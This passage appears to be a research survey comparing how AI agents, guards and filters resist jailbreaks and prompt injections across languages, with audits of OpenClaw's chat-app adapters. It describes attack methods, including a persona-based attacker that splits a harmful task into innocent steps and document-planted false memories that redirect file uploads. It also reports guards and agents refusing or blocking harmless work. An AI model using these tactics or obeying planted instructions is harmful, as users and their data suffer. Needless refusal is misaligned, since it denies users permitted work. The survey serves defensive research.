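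Chen and colleagues' counts suggest that a Hindi speaker's agent mostly encounters injections written in English. The gap describes that situation only if the attacks in the test were left in English too. The surrounding tools and documents stayed in English whether or not the attacks were translated.

Agents also did worse at ordinary tasks in languages other than English. An agent running on OpenAI's o1 answered 47.4% of general research questions correctly in English and 35.8% in the other languages, while results for mathematics and software repair, where most of the input is symbols or code, barely changed. In one Hindi example, the agent failed a task it had solved in English because it searched a document for a percentage instead of calculating it. Hofman and colleagues found no clear relation between how much ability agents lost in a given language and how much security they lost.

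### A test with small gaps in both directions

In *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is the agent's own user, so the attacks are jailbreaks. The researchers took 44 harmful scenarios from AgentHarm, an existing benchmark of agent misuse, and used four wordings of each, making 176 prompts. They ran these prompts in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, and adapted the agents' simulated tools to work in each language.

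The paper's automated attacker, STING, uses one model to invent a harmless-looking persona and split the crime into steps. In the paper's example, the goal is to post a fake video of a politician shaking hands with another man. The persona is a radio host reconstructing a moment that listeners claim to have heard. He asks for a summary of the callers' accounts, then a still image, then an animation, and finally a post on X. Another model writes the host's messages. After each reply, two judge models check whether the agent refused and whether it completed the step, and STING uses their feedback to rephrase the request or move on. For each prompt, STING can try up to ten personas, each with its own plan, and send up to ten messages per plan. The attack succeeds if the agent completes every step of any plan.

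Talokar and colleagues compare languages by how quickly the agent gives in. They use the hazard, a measure from medical statistics:

**hazard = P(this strategy succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed)**

The hazard ratio is the hazard in another language divided by the hazard in English for the same scenario. A ratio of 1.5 means that each new strategy is 1.5 times as likely to break the agent as in English. If the hazard in English is 5%, the attacker has a 40% chance of winning within ten strategies (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A ratio of 1.5 raises the hazard to 7.5% and the chance of winning to 54%. Comparing languages within the same scenario prevents a language from seeming less secure only because its scenarios were easier to attack.

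The researchers tested three models in all seven languages, which gives 18 comparisons with English. In five of them, the 95% confidence interval excludes 1:

| Model | Language | Hazard ratio, 95% interval | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 | easier to misuse |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 | easier to misuse |
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 1.04 to 1.64 | easier to misuse |
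| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | harder to misuse |
| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | harder to misuse |

All six intervals for GPT-5.1 include 1. With 18 comparisons, about one interval would exclude 1 by chance even if language made no difference, so the French and Hindi results, which only just exclude 1, could easily be noise. The Urdu and Telugu results are stronger, but they point in opposite directions even though these are the two lowest-resource languages in the test.

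Talokar and colleagues reasonably conclude that language has a limited effect, but their full results slightly favour English, which had the lowest attack success rate of the seven languages for two of the three models. For GPT-5.1, the rate was 44.3% in English and averaged 49.4% in the other languages. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 59.7% and 64.3%. Attacks on Qwen3-Next succeeded about 85% of the time, with no average difference between English and the other languages. A real gap of 5 points might not show up clearly in a test of this size, but it would be only a third of the gap that Hofman and colleagues found with GPT-5 mini.

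The study also used the AgentHarm score, which measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, for example whether it used the right tools in the right order. According to the paper's text, Urdu or Telugu is among the two worst languages for only one of the three models, but the full scores in the appendix place one of them among the two worst for all three. The differences are only a few points, with margins of error of about five, so neither version supports a strong claim about low-resource languages.

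Agents may be no safer in Telugu, only less able to carry out harmful tasks. To check this, Talokar and colleagues gave the same models the harmless versions of the AgentHarm tasks. Scores ranged from 74.0% to 79.2% across languages for Qwen3-Next, from 69.6% to 77.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 72.9% to 76.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. All three did slightly better in English than in any other language, and the lowest scores were in Ukrainian, French and Chinese. Lower general ability in low-resource languages therefore can't be hiding a large gap in safety.

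Imperfect tool use may explain the one strong result in favour of a low-resource language. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that Qwen3-Next often went along with the harmful request in Hindi and Telugu but made mistakes with its tools, so the output didn't meet the attacker's goal and didn't count as a success. Its AgentHarm score was slightly higher in Telugu than in English (74.1% against 72.6%). The hazard ratio well below 1 therefore mostly reflects the agent's failure to complete the task, not stronger safeguards.

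The result doesn't seem to depend on the attacks being planned in English. When the strategist wrote its plans in French, Hindi or Telugu instead, scores changed by at most 2.2 points. But the attacker that wrote the messages was a language model, and its Telugu messages differed most in meaning from the English versions, so a criminal fluent in Telugu might do better.

An attacker's success rate against GPT-5.1 rises from 44% in English alone to 77% when the attacker can try all seven languages. Part of this increase comes from having more attempts (up to 70 strategies instead of ten), as does part of the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured for combined low-resource languages. Talokar and colleagues don't report how well 70 strategies in English would do.

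### A joint test by nine governments and agencies

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the multilingual part, which covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information and has 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

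The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and they don't name the models. Model A is larger and closed, and model B is smaller and open-weight. On average across the languages, model A passed 46% of the tasks and model B passed 23%. The national teams give full results for several languages:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
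| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

Model A did best in English, while model B did better in French and Hindi than in English. Across the nine languages, pass rates ranged from 33% to 57% for model A and from 14% to 35% for model B. Seah and colleagues found no pattern that held for both models and all kinds of task.

These pass rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with ability. The test has three kinds of task. In 93 tasks, the user asks for something harmful, and the agent passes by refusing. In 38, the user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page the agent reads contains an injection, and the agent passes if the injection fails. The remaining 25 are harmless but risky if done carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes these by doing the job safely or asking a sensible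 question.

An agent fails a harmless task if it refuses or can't work its tools, even though it has harmed nobody. In English, agents failed around 30% of harmless tasks in these ways. In injection tests, weak ability can instead improve the score, because an agent that misreads the planted instruction or can't complete the theft may count as having resisted it. Refusing the user's harmless request also counts as a failure in these tests. Poor Farsi, for example, could therefore lower an agent's score on harmless tasks and raise it on injection tests, with no change in its safeguards.

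In the Canadian team's tests, both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user was harmless, even with an injection present. But many more tool calls failed in Farsi, and agents that began a harmful task often finished it in English but got only partway in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The table separates the results by kind of task, which gives a clearer picture. Each cell lists model A's figure first. The English and Japanese figures come from Japan's team, which labelled its models separately, but its English results suggest that its A and B are the same models as A and B in the other results. The Kiswahili figures combine the Kenyan team's separate results for fraud and leaks.

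| Language | Refuses a malicious user (93 tasks) | Resists an injection (38 tasks) | Handles a risky task safely (25 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% / 33% | 66% / 8% | 68% / 28% |
| Hindi | 41% / 31% | 61% / 11% | 56% / 32% |
| Japanese | 44% / 27% | 58% / 13% | 72% / 35% |
| Kiswahili | 33% / 13% | 79% / 32% | 72% / 28% |

With a malicious user, both models refused most often in English, except that model B was safer in French than in English on every kind of task. With injections, the advantage of English mostly disappears. Model B resisted them least often in English. In Kiswahili, both models refused malicious users much less often than in English but resisted injections more often. At least on these tasks, someone who tested only jailbreaks would have wrongly concluded that Kiswahili speakers' agents are easier to hijack than English speakers' agents.

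The Kiswahili result may be unreliable, though. Model A passed all 13 fraud injections in Kiswahili and model B passed none. In English, they passed about four and two respectively. On the 25 injections aimed at sensitive data, model A did worse in Kiswahili than in English (68% against 84%). The all-or-nothing split on fraud might reflect a technical quirk or the way one team applied the grading rules. The other differences are small in absolute terms. For example, model A's 8-point drop on injections in Japanese comes to three tasks. The participants also ran each combination of model and language only once.

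The participants also translated the simulated tools and the text inside them, which Hofman and colleagues left in English, and adapted some tasks to local circumstances. For example, the Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money. Translated tools sometimes broke because a name in the task no longer matched the name in the tool. In one Hindi task, an agent failed because it translated people's names into English before looking them up. Such errors make an agent look less able in a language, when the test may be at fault.

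Model B often answered in the wrong language. Its final output matched the language of the task 91% of the time in French, 74% in Kiswahili, 71% in Hindi and only about 50% in Telugu, while model A's almost always matched. Whatever the attack rates are, a Telugu speaker who uses an agent like model B may therefore have to check its actions in English.

### Who grades the answers

Seah and colleagues had both people and two judge models grade every run, to see whether the models could replace people. The judges did badly, with one disagreeing with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The appendices don't quite match these ranges, since Singapore's team puts the weaker judge's disagreement in Hindi at 44% for fraud and 52% for leaks. The weaker judge's developer says the model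 supports only English.

The judges were usually too lenient. In one case the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. They also tended to pass agents that had started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which the human graders counted as partial compliance. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than the human graders.

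Japan's results show that a judge model can be more wrong in one language than in another, which distorts the measured gap between them. On injections, people found that model A passed 66% of the tasks in English and 58% in Japanese. One judge model's scores put the pass rates at 26% and 29%. Japanese was therefore 3 points safer by the judge's scores, although people had found English safer by 8 points.

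Human graders on each national team graded their own language, so a difference between two languages may partly come from a difference between the teams. The teams disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Even for English, the French team reports a pass rate of 60% for model A and the Canadian team reports 57%, so a 3-point gap between languages is no larger than the gap between two reports of the same results.

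Talokar and colleagues also relied on judge models, but theirs agreed with people much better. Of the refusals their judge flagged, 98% were correct, and it flagged 93% of the refusals that people had identified. The judge that checked for completed steps did about as well. One likely reason is that these judges had narrower tasks, such as deciding whether the agent had refused rather than whether a whole run was safe. But the researchers pooled these results across all seven languages, which could hide weaker grading in one of them.

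### Attacks that wait in memory

Many assistants now remember things about their users between conversations, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents that made an assistant store a false fact about its user, for example that she always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The harm comes in a later conversation, when the assistant recalls the false fact and acts on it.

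The attack works only if the assistant stores the false memory, recalls it later and lets it affect what it does. Language could matter at each stage. In the main test, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories meant to steer an agent's actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. The assistants recalled stored memories 94% to 98% of the time when the user's later task was on a related subject, and 13% to 18% of the time when it wasn't. After recalling a memory in a related task, they acted as the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of cases. The documents came mostly from English-language sources, such as company filings, Enron emails and English Wikipedia.

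A mismatch between languages might accidentally protect people at the recall stage. Some memory systems turn each memory and each new request into a list of numbers, then recall the memories whose numbers are closest to the request's. Texts with the same meaning in different languages don't always get similar numbers. Using a small multilingual model, Talokar and colleagues found that their attack messages had an average similarity to the English version of 0.75 in French but 0.51 in Telugu. Part of that difference arose because the messages weren't exact translations. Still, an assistant might recall a memory planted in English less often when its user writes in Telugu.

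Any such protection would disappear if the attacker wrote the memory in Telugu, and it might not exist at all in systems that use a language model to choose which memories to recall, as the main test did. The victim would also lose some of the benefit of her real memories for the same reason.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the disagreement with confidence.

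| | Hofman and colleagues | Talokar and colleagues | Seah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | several kinds, combined | the user | the user, an outsider or nobody |
| Text in the other language | the task, and perhaps the attack | the user's messages and the tools | the task, the tools and the injections |
| Tasks per language | 400 | 176, from 44 scenarios | 156 |
| Attempts | fixed attacks | up to 10 strategies of 10 messages | fixed attacks |
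| Models | GPT-5 mini, Qwen2 7B | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Next | two unnamed models |
| Result | English usually safer, often by a lot | small gaps both ways | depends on the model and task |

The effect of language depends on who the attacker is. In the joint exercise, refusals of malicious users were usually weaker outside English, while resistance to injections was sometimes stronger. Talokar and colleagues tested only malicious users, and the two models that showed a gap did slightly better in English, which is roughly compatible with the joint exercise. But the type of attacker can't explain the large gap that Hofman and colleagues found. If most of their attacks work like injections, the joint exercise suggests that the gap should be small or mixed. If most work like jailbreaks, the gap is still about three times what Talokar and colleagues found for GPT-5.1.

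A more promising explanation is that the studies differed in which text was in the other language. If the attacks in the tests by Hofman and colleagues stayed in English, the agent would have understood them perfectly but the user's request slightly less well, which is the worst combination for the user. In the joint exercise, the injections were in the same language as the task, so any weakness in that language would have weakened the attack too. This would explain why Hofman's team found a large gap and the joint exercise found a mixed one. But the explanation depends on the less certain reading of what Hofman's team translated. An experiment that varied the language of the task and the language of the attack separately would show whether it is right.

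A model's age doesn't explain much about its language gap by itself. Newer chat models often have smaller gaps, but in the agent tests by Hofman and colleagues, the newer GPT-5 mini had a gap of 14.6 points, compared with about 9 for Qwen2 7B. GPT-5 mini was safer than Qwen in most languages, but its lead was bigger in English than in other languages. Size and reasoning may matter more than age. Without a reasoning step, GPT-5.1 had an AgentHarm score of 34.1% in English and 40.5% in Telugu. With a medium amount of reasoning, the scores fell to 30.3% and 32.9%. That reduced the difference from 6.4 points to 2.6, but the margins of error are wide enough that the reduction could be chance. All the named models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

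**The number of attempts** could hide a gap between languages if a persistent attacker eventually succeeds in all of them. This may partly explain the result for Qwen3-Next, where about 85% of attacks succeeded, leaving little room for differences. It doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.1 well, because more than half of those attacks failed. The hazard ratio also compares languages strategy by strategy, so it would reveal a gap even if the final success rates were similar. Talokar and colleagues also found no consistent disadvantage outside English when they sent the original harmful requests as single messages.

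Chance explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. The joint exercise had only 38 injection tasks per language, so it could have missed a 10-point gap or shown one that doesn't exist. Hofman and colleagues used 400 tasks, so the gaps of more than 20 points they found for Chinese, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi and Korean are too large to be due to chance. Their gaps of 6 to 8 points for Spanish, Italian, Russian, German and Hebrew are much less certain.

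The ratio between languages is more useful than the gap in points for deciding how worried to be. For GPT-5 mini, the average rate that Hofman and colleagues measured outside English is 1.4 times the English rate, and the Chinese rate is 1.8 times the English rate. In Talokar and colleagues' results, the average ratio is 1.1 for GPT-5.1 and 1.0 for Qwen3-Next. In the joint exercise, model B failed on injections slightly less often in Japanese than in English, a ratio of 0.95.

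The choice of model makes at least as much difference as any of these. In English alone, attackers succeeded 1.9 times as often against Qwen3-Next as against GPT-5.1, and model A in the joint exercise passed twice as many tasks as model B. Someone who speaks a poorly served language but uses a strong agent could therefore be safer than an English speaker with a weak one.

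## Tests of guards and filters in several languages

An agent may work well in a language but depend on a guard that doesn't. Suppose a Turkish speaker asks her agent to pay an electricity bill. The agent reads the bill and drafts a call to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number. Before the call goes through, a guard reads her request, the agent's actions so far and the drafted call, then allows or blocks the payment. The guard may need to understand her Turkish request to tell the electricity company's account from a thief's.

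A guard has to run at every step, so developers have a reason to use a small, cheap model, and small models tend to work well in fewer languages. Other filters scan each message or web page before the agent reads it. The attacker's language matters most for these filters because they have to recognise the attack from its text.

### A test that changes only the user's language

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards like the one in the Turkish example. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, consists of 1,220 fixed steps, 352 of them unsafe, from recorded agent runs in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. They translated the 58 user requests behind these steps into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and changed nothing else, so if a guard's verdict changes between languages, the change can't come from a different action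 or attack. The attacks stayed in English, like most of the real injections that Chen and colleagues collected.

A guard's verdict can also change for trivial reasons. To measure this, the researchers gave each guard a placebo, which was the English request with only its spacing changed. The flip rate is the share of steps on which a guard's verdict differs from its verdict on the original request.

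**placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate after translation − flip rate after the placebo**

ShieldAgent, a guard with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the requests were in Swahili and 1.6% after the placebo. Subtracting the placebo rate gives an adjusted rate of 10.5 percentage points, the highest in the study.

The tests covered 19 guards, including one control. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted rate was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Three of the nine account for about 60% of the Amharic average, and the rates for the other six range from about 1 to 4 points. Rewording the requests in English had less effect. Across six kinds of rewording, no general-purpose model exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points.

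A flipped verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. ShieldAgent blocks 44% of harmless steps in English and 4 to 8 points fewer in the other languages, while it catches about as many attacks. The guard with the least stable verdicts thus became slightly more accurate. Error rates are a better guide to what users would experience:

| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, English | Amharic | Attacks caught, English | Amharic |
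|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 1.2% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | 38.8% | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.2% | 28.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | 15.8% | 54.0% | 46.6% |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | 8.9% | 89.2% | 89.5% |

Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless steps after translation, and none missed significantly more attacks. But several blocked steps so readily in English that they could become much less accurate before missing an attack. Three of them caught every attack in English but also blocked 30% to 35% of harmless steps.

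Recall, the share of attacks caught, fell clearly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest drop was 7.4 points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. That guard already misses nearly half of attacks in English, so an Amharic speaker loses far more protection by using it instead of Gemini than by writing in Amharic instead of English.

The strongest commercial models' results barely changed across languages, though the evidence for low-resource languages is thin. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested Claude Sonnet 5 only in German, French and Turkish. They tested Gemini in all five languages, but it gave the same verdicts when they removed the user's request. The recorded steps evidently contain enough information for a strong model to spot an attack without the request. The test therefore can't show how well Gemini would use an Amharic request when the request matters, as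 with a payment that is legitimate only because the user asked for it.

### Why translation changes the verdict

In about 60% of the steps, the agent's notes restate the request in English. TS-Guard and Nemotron Nano 9B flipped more often on these steps, perhaps because the notes no longer seemed to match the request. Several of the guards that blocked more harmless steps showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that they treat a request in another language as suspicious in itself. The researchers had predicted that flips would concentrate where nothing restated the request, and they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data. An agent that wrote its notes in the user's language would avoid the mismatch but give the guard more text in a language it may handle poorly, so the gap in real use could be smaller or larger.

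A few requests also strongly affect the averages. For example, on a request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps in English but 92% in Turkish. The benchmark has only 58 requests, and the researchers acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

Amharic is the only language in the test with a non-Latin script, so its results could reflect the script, the shortage of training text or both. The guards did not consistently block more in Swahili, which is in the same resource class, and this hints that script matters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how guards can learn to score text as more unsafe just because it is in a non-Latin script. But script can't be the whole explanation, because Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked almost as many extra harmless steps in German (4.7 points) as in Amharic (5.0).

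Demirkiran and Ernstberger work for Kontext, a security company, and may have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in guards. But they registered their hypothesis and the first three languages before running the guards, and they released all 489,000 verdicts.

### What each error costs the user

When a guard blocks a harmless step, the task stops or the user has to approve the step. TS-Guard blocks 7.1% of harmless steps in English and 10.7% in German. If blocks were independent, a five-step task would have a 31% chance of at least one needless block in English (1 − 0.929⁵) and a 43% chance in German (1 − 0.893⁵). In practice, blocks cluster in certain requests, so fewer tasks would be affected, but some would be almost impossible to finish.

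Chen and colleagues tested a filter that reads web pages. It wrongly flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. Users who often meet such failures may turn the filter off or approve whatever it flags, which leaves them without its protection against real attacks.

An attack that a guard misses can cost the user money immediately. Nemotron Nano 9B lets through 46 of every 100 unsafe steps in English and about 53 in Amharic. If users and their banks catch the same share of these missed steps in both languages, the expected loss is about 16% higher in Amharic. With Gemini as the guard, about two of every 100 would get through in either language.

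### Filters that screen messages

Talokar and colleagues tested two ready-made filters against STING, their automated attacker. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and OpenAI's moderation tool looks for harmful content. The researchers also tested a safety instruction telling the agent to refuse once a conversation revealed a harmful plan. The table shows the relative reduction in the AgentHarm score (how much of the harmful task the agent carried out), with Qwen3-Next as the agent.

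| Language | Prompt Guard 2 | OpenAI moderation | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% |
| Chinese | 2.4% | 12.0% | 38.2% |
| French | 0.3% | 17.2% | 34.8% |
| Ukrainian | 0.4% | 10.8% | 33.3% |
| Hindi | 0.8% | 7.7% | 40.5% |
| Urdu | 0.1% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Telugu | 0.0% | 2.4% | 36.7% |

Prompt Guard reduced the score by 3.8% in English, from about 68 to about 65, and by an average of 0.7% in other languages. The English reduction was so small that speakers of other languages missed out on almost nothing. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, Prompt Guard reduced the score more in Telugu (1.5%) than in English (0.3%).

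The gap is more important for OpenAI's tool, which worked better in French than in English but much worse in Hindi, Urdu and especially Telugu. Talokar and colleagues give no margins of error for these results, so the exact order of the languages is uncertain.

The safety instruction worked about equally well in all seven languages, probably because it relies on the agent's own model, which handles them all well. The instruction reduced performance on harmless tasks by about 6%. Llama Guard, another of Meta's filters, rejected 47.2% of harmless prompts in a preliminary test.

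Each of STING's steps looks innocent, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect. These results concern malicious users and don't show whether the same filters would catch an instruction a stranger planted in a Telugu web page.

The filters did better on ordinary jailbreaks. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the filters on jailbreaks in English and ten other languages, including Bengali, Burmese, Swahili and Telugu. Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the jailbreaks and OpenAI's tool caught 28.5%. That reverses their ranking in the STING test, so a filter's score on one kind of attack is a poor guide to its score on another. Large models did far better when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was safe. GPT-5 caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them, although 14.5% of the prompts that Claude flagged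 were harmless.

### Which languages vendors support

Many developers buy a filter instead of building one. Microsoft says its filter, *Prompt Shields*, screens users' prompts for jailbreaks and third-party data for planted instructions. The documentation lists eight languages on which the company trained and tested the filter: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. All eight are in the two best-resourced classes of Joshi and colleagues' ranking, and Hindi is not on the list. Microsoft says the filter can work in many other languages, but that quality might vary and customers should run their own tests.

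Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supports a longer list of languages, most of them added recently. It announced support for Spanish and French in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* (2024). Six months later, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier that supports up to 60 languages. The Classic tier still covers prompt attacks only in English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. For text filtering in the Standard tier, that list marks Arabic as "optimized and supported" and Amharic as only "supported", but these labels don't measure how many attacks the filter catches.

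Language coverage can also depend on where a customer allows its data to be processed. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the Standard tier's protection against prompt attacks as more consistent, but this tier uses cross-Region inference, so AWS may process the text in a different data-centre region. A bank with strict rules about where its data goes might have to stay on the Classic tier, leaving customers who write in Turkish with a filter that doesn't officially support their language.

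The two companies' language lists aren't fully comparable either. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts, so its list is weaker evidence about text planted by an outsider.

### Training guards in more languages

Developers can close much of the gap in jailbreak detection by training on more languages. Jiang and colleagues' detector caught 10.6% of the jailbreaks in their test when trained only on English examples, and 97.3% when trained on examples in all 11 languages. The increase was so large partly because their method worked badly with English data alone. A standard classifier built on the same base model improved less, from 47.3% to 97.0%.

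The detector also worked in languages it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers left one language at a time out of training and tested the detector on it, recall ranged from 83% in Burmese to 100% in Urdu and Javanese. The percentages are consistent with about 30 test jailbreaks per language, so the detector probably missed five in Burmese.

When the team skipped its quality checks on the translated training examples, the share of flagged prompts that were harmless rose from 0.3% to 5.0%. The team made its multilingual examples by translating English jailbreaks, so the detector might do worse on attacks that native speakers write from scratch.

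The best direct comparison for prompt injections covers only English and Bengali. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) tests a guard that combines a small language model with a simpler classifier that counts short sequences of characters. When the guard flags a document, it adds a warning for the agent's model rather than blocking the document. Across seven models, the guard reduced the average attack success rate from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bengali.

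Attacks succeeded less often in Bengali than in English before the defence, and at almost the same rate afterwards. The guard reduced attack success more for English speakers, though their rate remained slightly higher. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, accounts for much of the difference between the reductions. Without it, the average reductions are 6.4 points in English and 4.8 in Bengali.

The warning also reduced the share of attacked tasks in which Qwen3.5-9B both resisted the injection and finished the user's work, from 19% to 2%. Muhtadi and Tazwar generated their attacks from templates and translated them by machine, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the templates or traces of machine translation.

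Real injections in low-resource languages would make better training data, but public collections contain hardly any. English appears in 89% of the injections that Chen and colleagues gathered, and none are in Amharic, Swahili, Tamil or Telugu. A small detector they trained on this collection beat every large model they tested, but they don't report its accuracy by language.

Some developers try to build guards that don't need training examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a classifier on 13 high-resource languages. The classifier is meant to work for the other languages in each cluster too. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses training data designed to remove the script shortcut and tracks progress on an outside benchmark with 17 languages. That benchmark includes Hindi and Thai but no language from the three lowest resource classes, so good results on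 it wouldn't show that the guard works in Amharic.

### Translating into English first

A developer with a good English guard could translate everything before the guard reads it. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports that a guard with a translation step caught over 96% of attacks in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, with false alarms below 2.1% and a delay of at most 56 milliseconds. But machine translation works well for all five languages, so the results may not carry over to Amharic. In the agent tests by Hofman and colleagues, translation helped on average but not in Hebrew.

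Translation can change the details that a guard needs. While preparing their 58 Amharic requests, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found and repaired errors in four. In one, "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner", and in others "highest-rated" had become "highly rated". If translating an Amharic request into English introduced similar errors, a guard might block a booking the user had asked for or approve one she hadn't.

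Translating every page and message would also cost money and slow the agent down. An outside translation service would receive the user's private messages. A translator built on a language model would process the attacker's text, so the attacker could target it as well as the agent.

A strong general model could act as the guard without any translation, but it would cost far more than a small detector. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the strongest commercial models cost between $19 and $181 to check 1,000 web pages, while the researchers' own small detector cost $0.18.

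For guards that check an agent's actions, translating only the user's request may be a better compromise. Requests are short, and each task needs only one translation. An attacker also has little opportunity to interfere, because the text comes from the user. The guard could read the translation next to the original, which would remove the apparent mismatch with an agent's English notes. This wouldn't help a filter recognise an attack written in Telugu. Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't test the approach, but it would be cheap to try, since their entire study cost about $1,460 in computing.

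## Audits and incident reports: agents reached through messaging apps

The software that connects an agent to a chat app must accept or reject each message before a model or a guard reads it. That software differs from app to app, so two people using the same model in the same language may face different risks because one uses Telegram and the other uses WeChat.

Most of the evidence concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computer or a rented server and instruct through a chat app. It came out in November 2025 under another name and became popular within weeks. It can run commands, read files, control a browser and send messages, usually with its owner's full permissions on that machine.

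### How an agent connects to a chat app

OpenClaw's *Chat channels*, the official list, has 28 entries, which connect in quite different ways:

| App | How OpenClaw connects |
|---|---|
| Telegram | a bot account with its own access token |
| WhatsApp | an account the user links by scanning a QR code |
| Slack | an app that someone installs in the workspace |
| iMessage | a Mac signed in to an Apple account |
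| LINE | a bot account on LINE's official messaging interface |
| Zalo | a bot account, or the user's own account |
| WeChat | a bot on Tencent's service, for private chats only |
| KakaoTalk | not on the list |

A Telegram or LINE bot has its own account, so a stranger has to find that account before messaging it. On WhatsApp, the agent can share its owner's number, which strangers may already have. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends a separate phone number for the agent in most setups.

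Each messaging app has its own adapter, a small program that receives the messages. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), the adapter checks the sender against a list of approved people and passes the message to a central program called the gateway. From there, the message goes to the model, along with OpenClaw's instructions, memory and chat history.

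Whoever sets up the agent has to decide who may write to it. In most apps, a stranger's message doesn't reach the model by default. Instead, the stranger gets a pairing code, which the owner can use to approve them. The adapter also has to identify who sent each message, which is harder in the many apps that give people both a permanent ID and a name they can change.

OpenClaw's list of approved senders controls who can start the agent, but an approved person's message may quote something a stranger wrote. By default, OpenClaw passes quoted text and thread history to the model even if the people who wrote it aren't approved. Owners can filter this text, but the developers don't regard its presence alone as a security flaw.

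### Flaws in the channel adapters

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories (notices of security flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the channel adapters. The detailed analysis covers only the 35 channel advisories in their February count, which affect 15 integrations.

| What went wrong | Advisories | Apps named as examples |
|---|---|---|
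| The adapter let unapproved people past the sender list | 13 | Telegram, Discord, Matrix, Feishu, Google Chat, Nextcloud Talk, iMessage |
| The adapter didn't check that a message really came from the app | 10 | Slack, Discord, Matrix, Telegram, and the phone services Twilio and Telnyx |
| The adapter leaked credentials or let planted text through to the model | 12 | Telegram, Slack |

The sender-list flaws arose because adapters recognised approved people by names that others could take. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone could choose the same display name as an approved person. Telegram usernames are unique, but a person can give one up, and whoever claimed it next would have gained access to the agent. OpenClaw's tests had checked that username matching worked, because the developers considered it a feature. They have since switched both adapters to permanent IDs and written a repair tool that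 replaces old Telegram usernames with ID numbers.

The authentication flaws affect apps that deliver messages by sending a request to the agent's web address. These requests normally carry a cryptographic signature that proves where they came from. If the adapter doesn't check the signature, an outsider may be able to forge a message from an approved person. Some adapters skipped the check on purpose in certain network setups, and OpenClaw's documentation page for Twilio described this option as "less secure".

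In the third class, some adapters wrote access tokens into log files, where other people or programs might find them. Others passed text from the app to the model without cleaning it first, which gave attackers a way to inject prompts.

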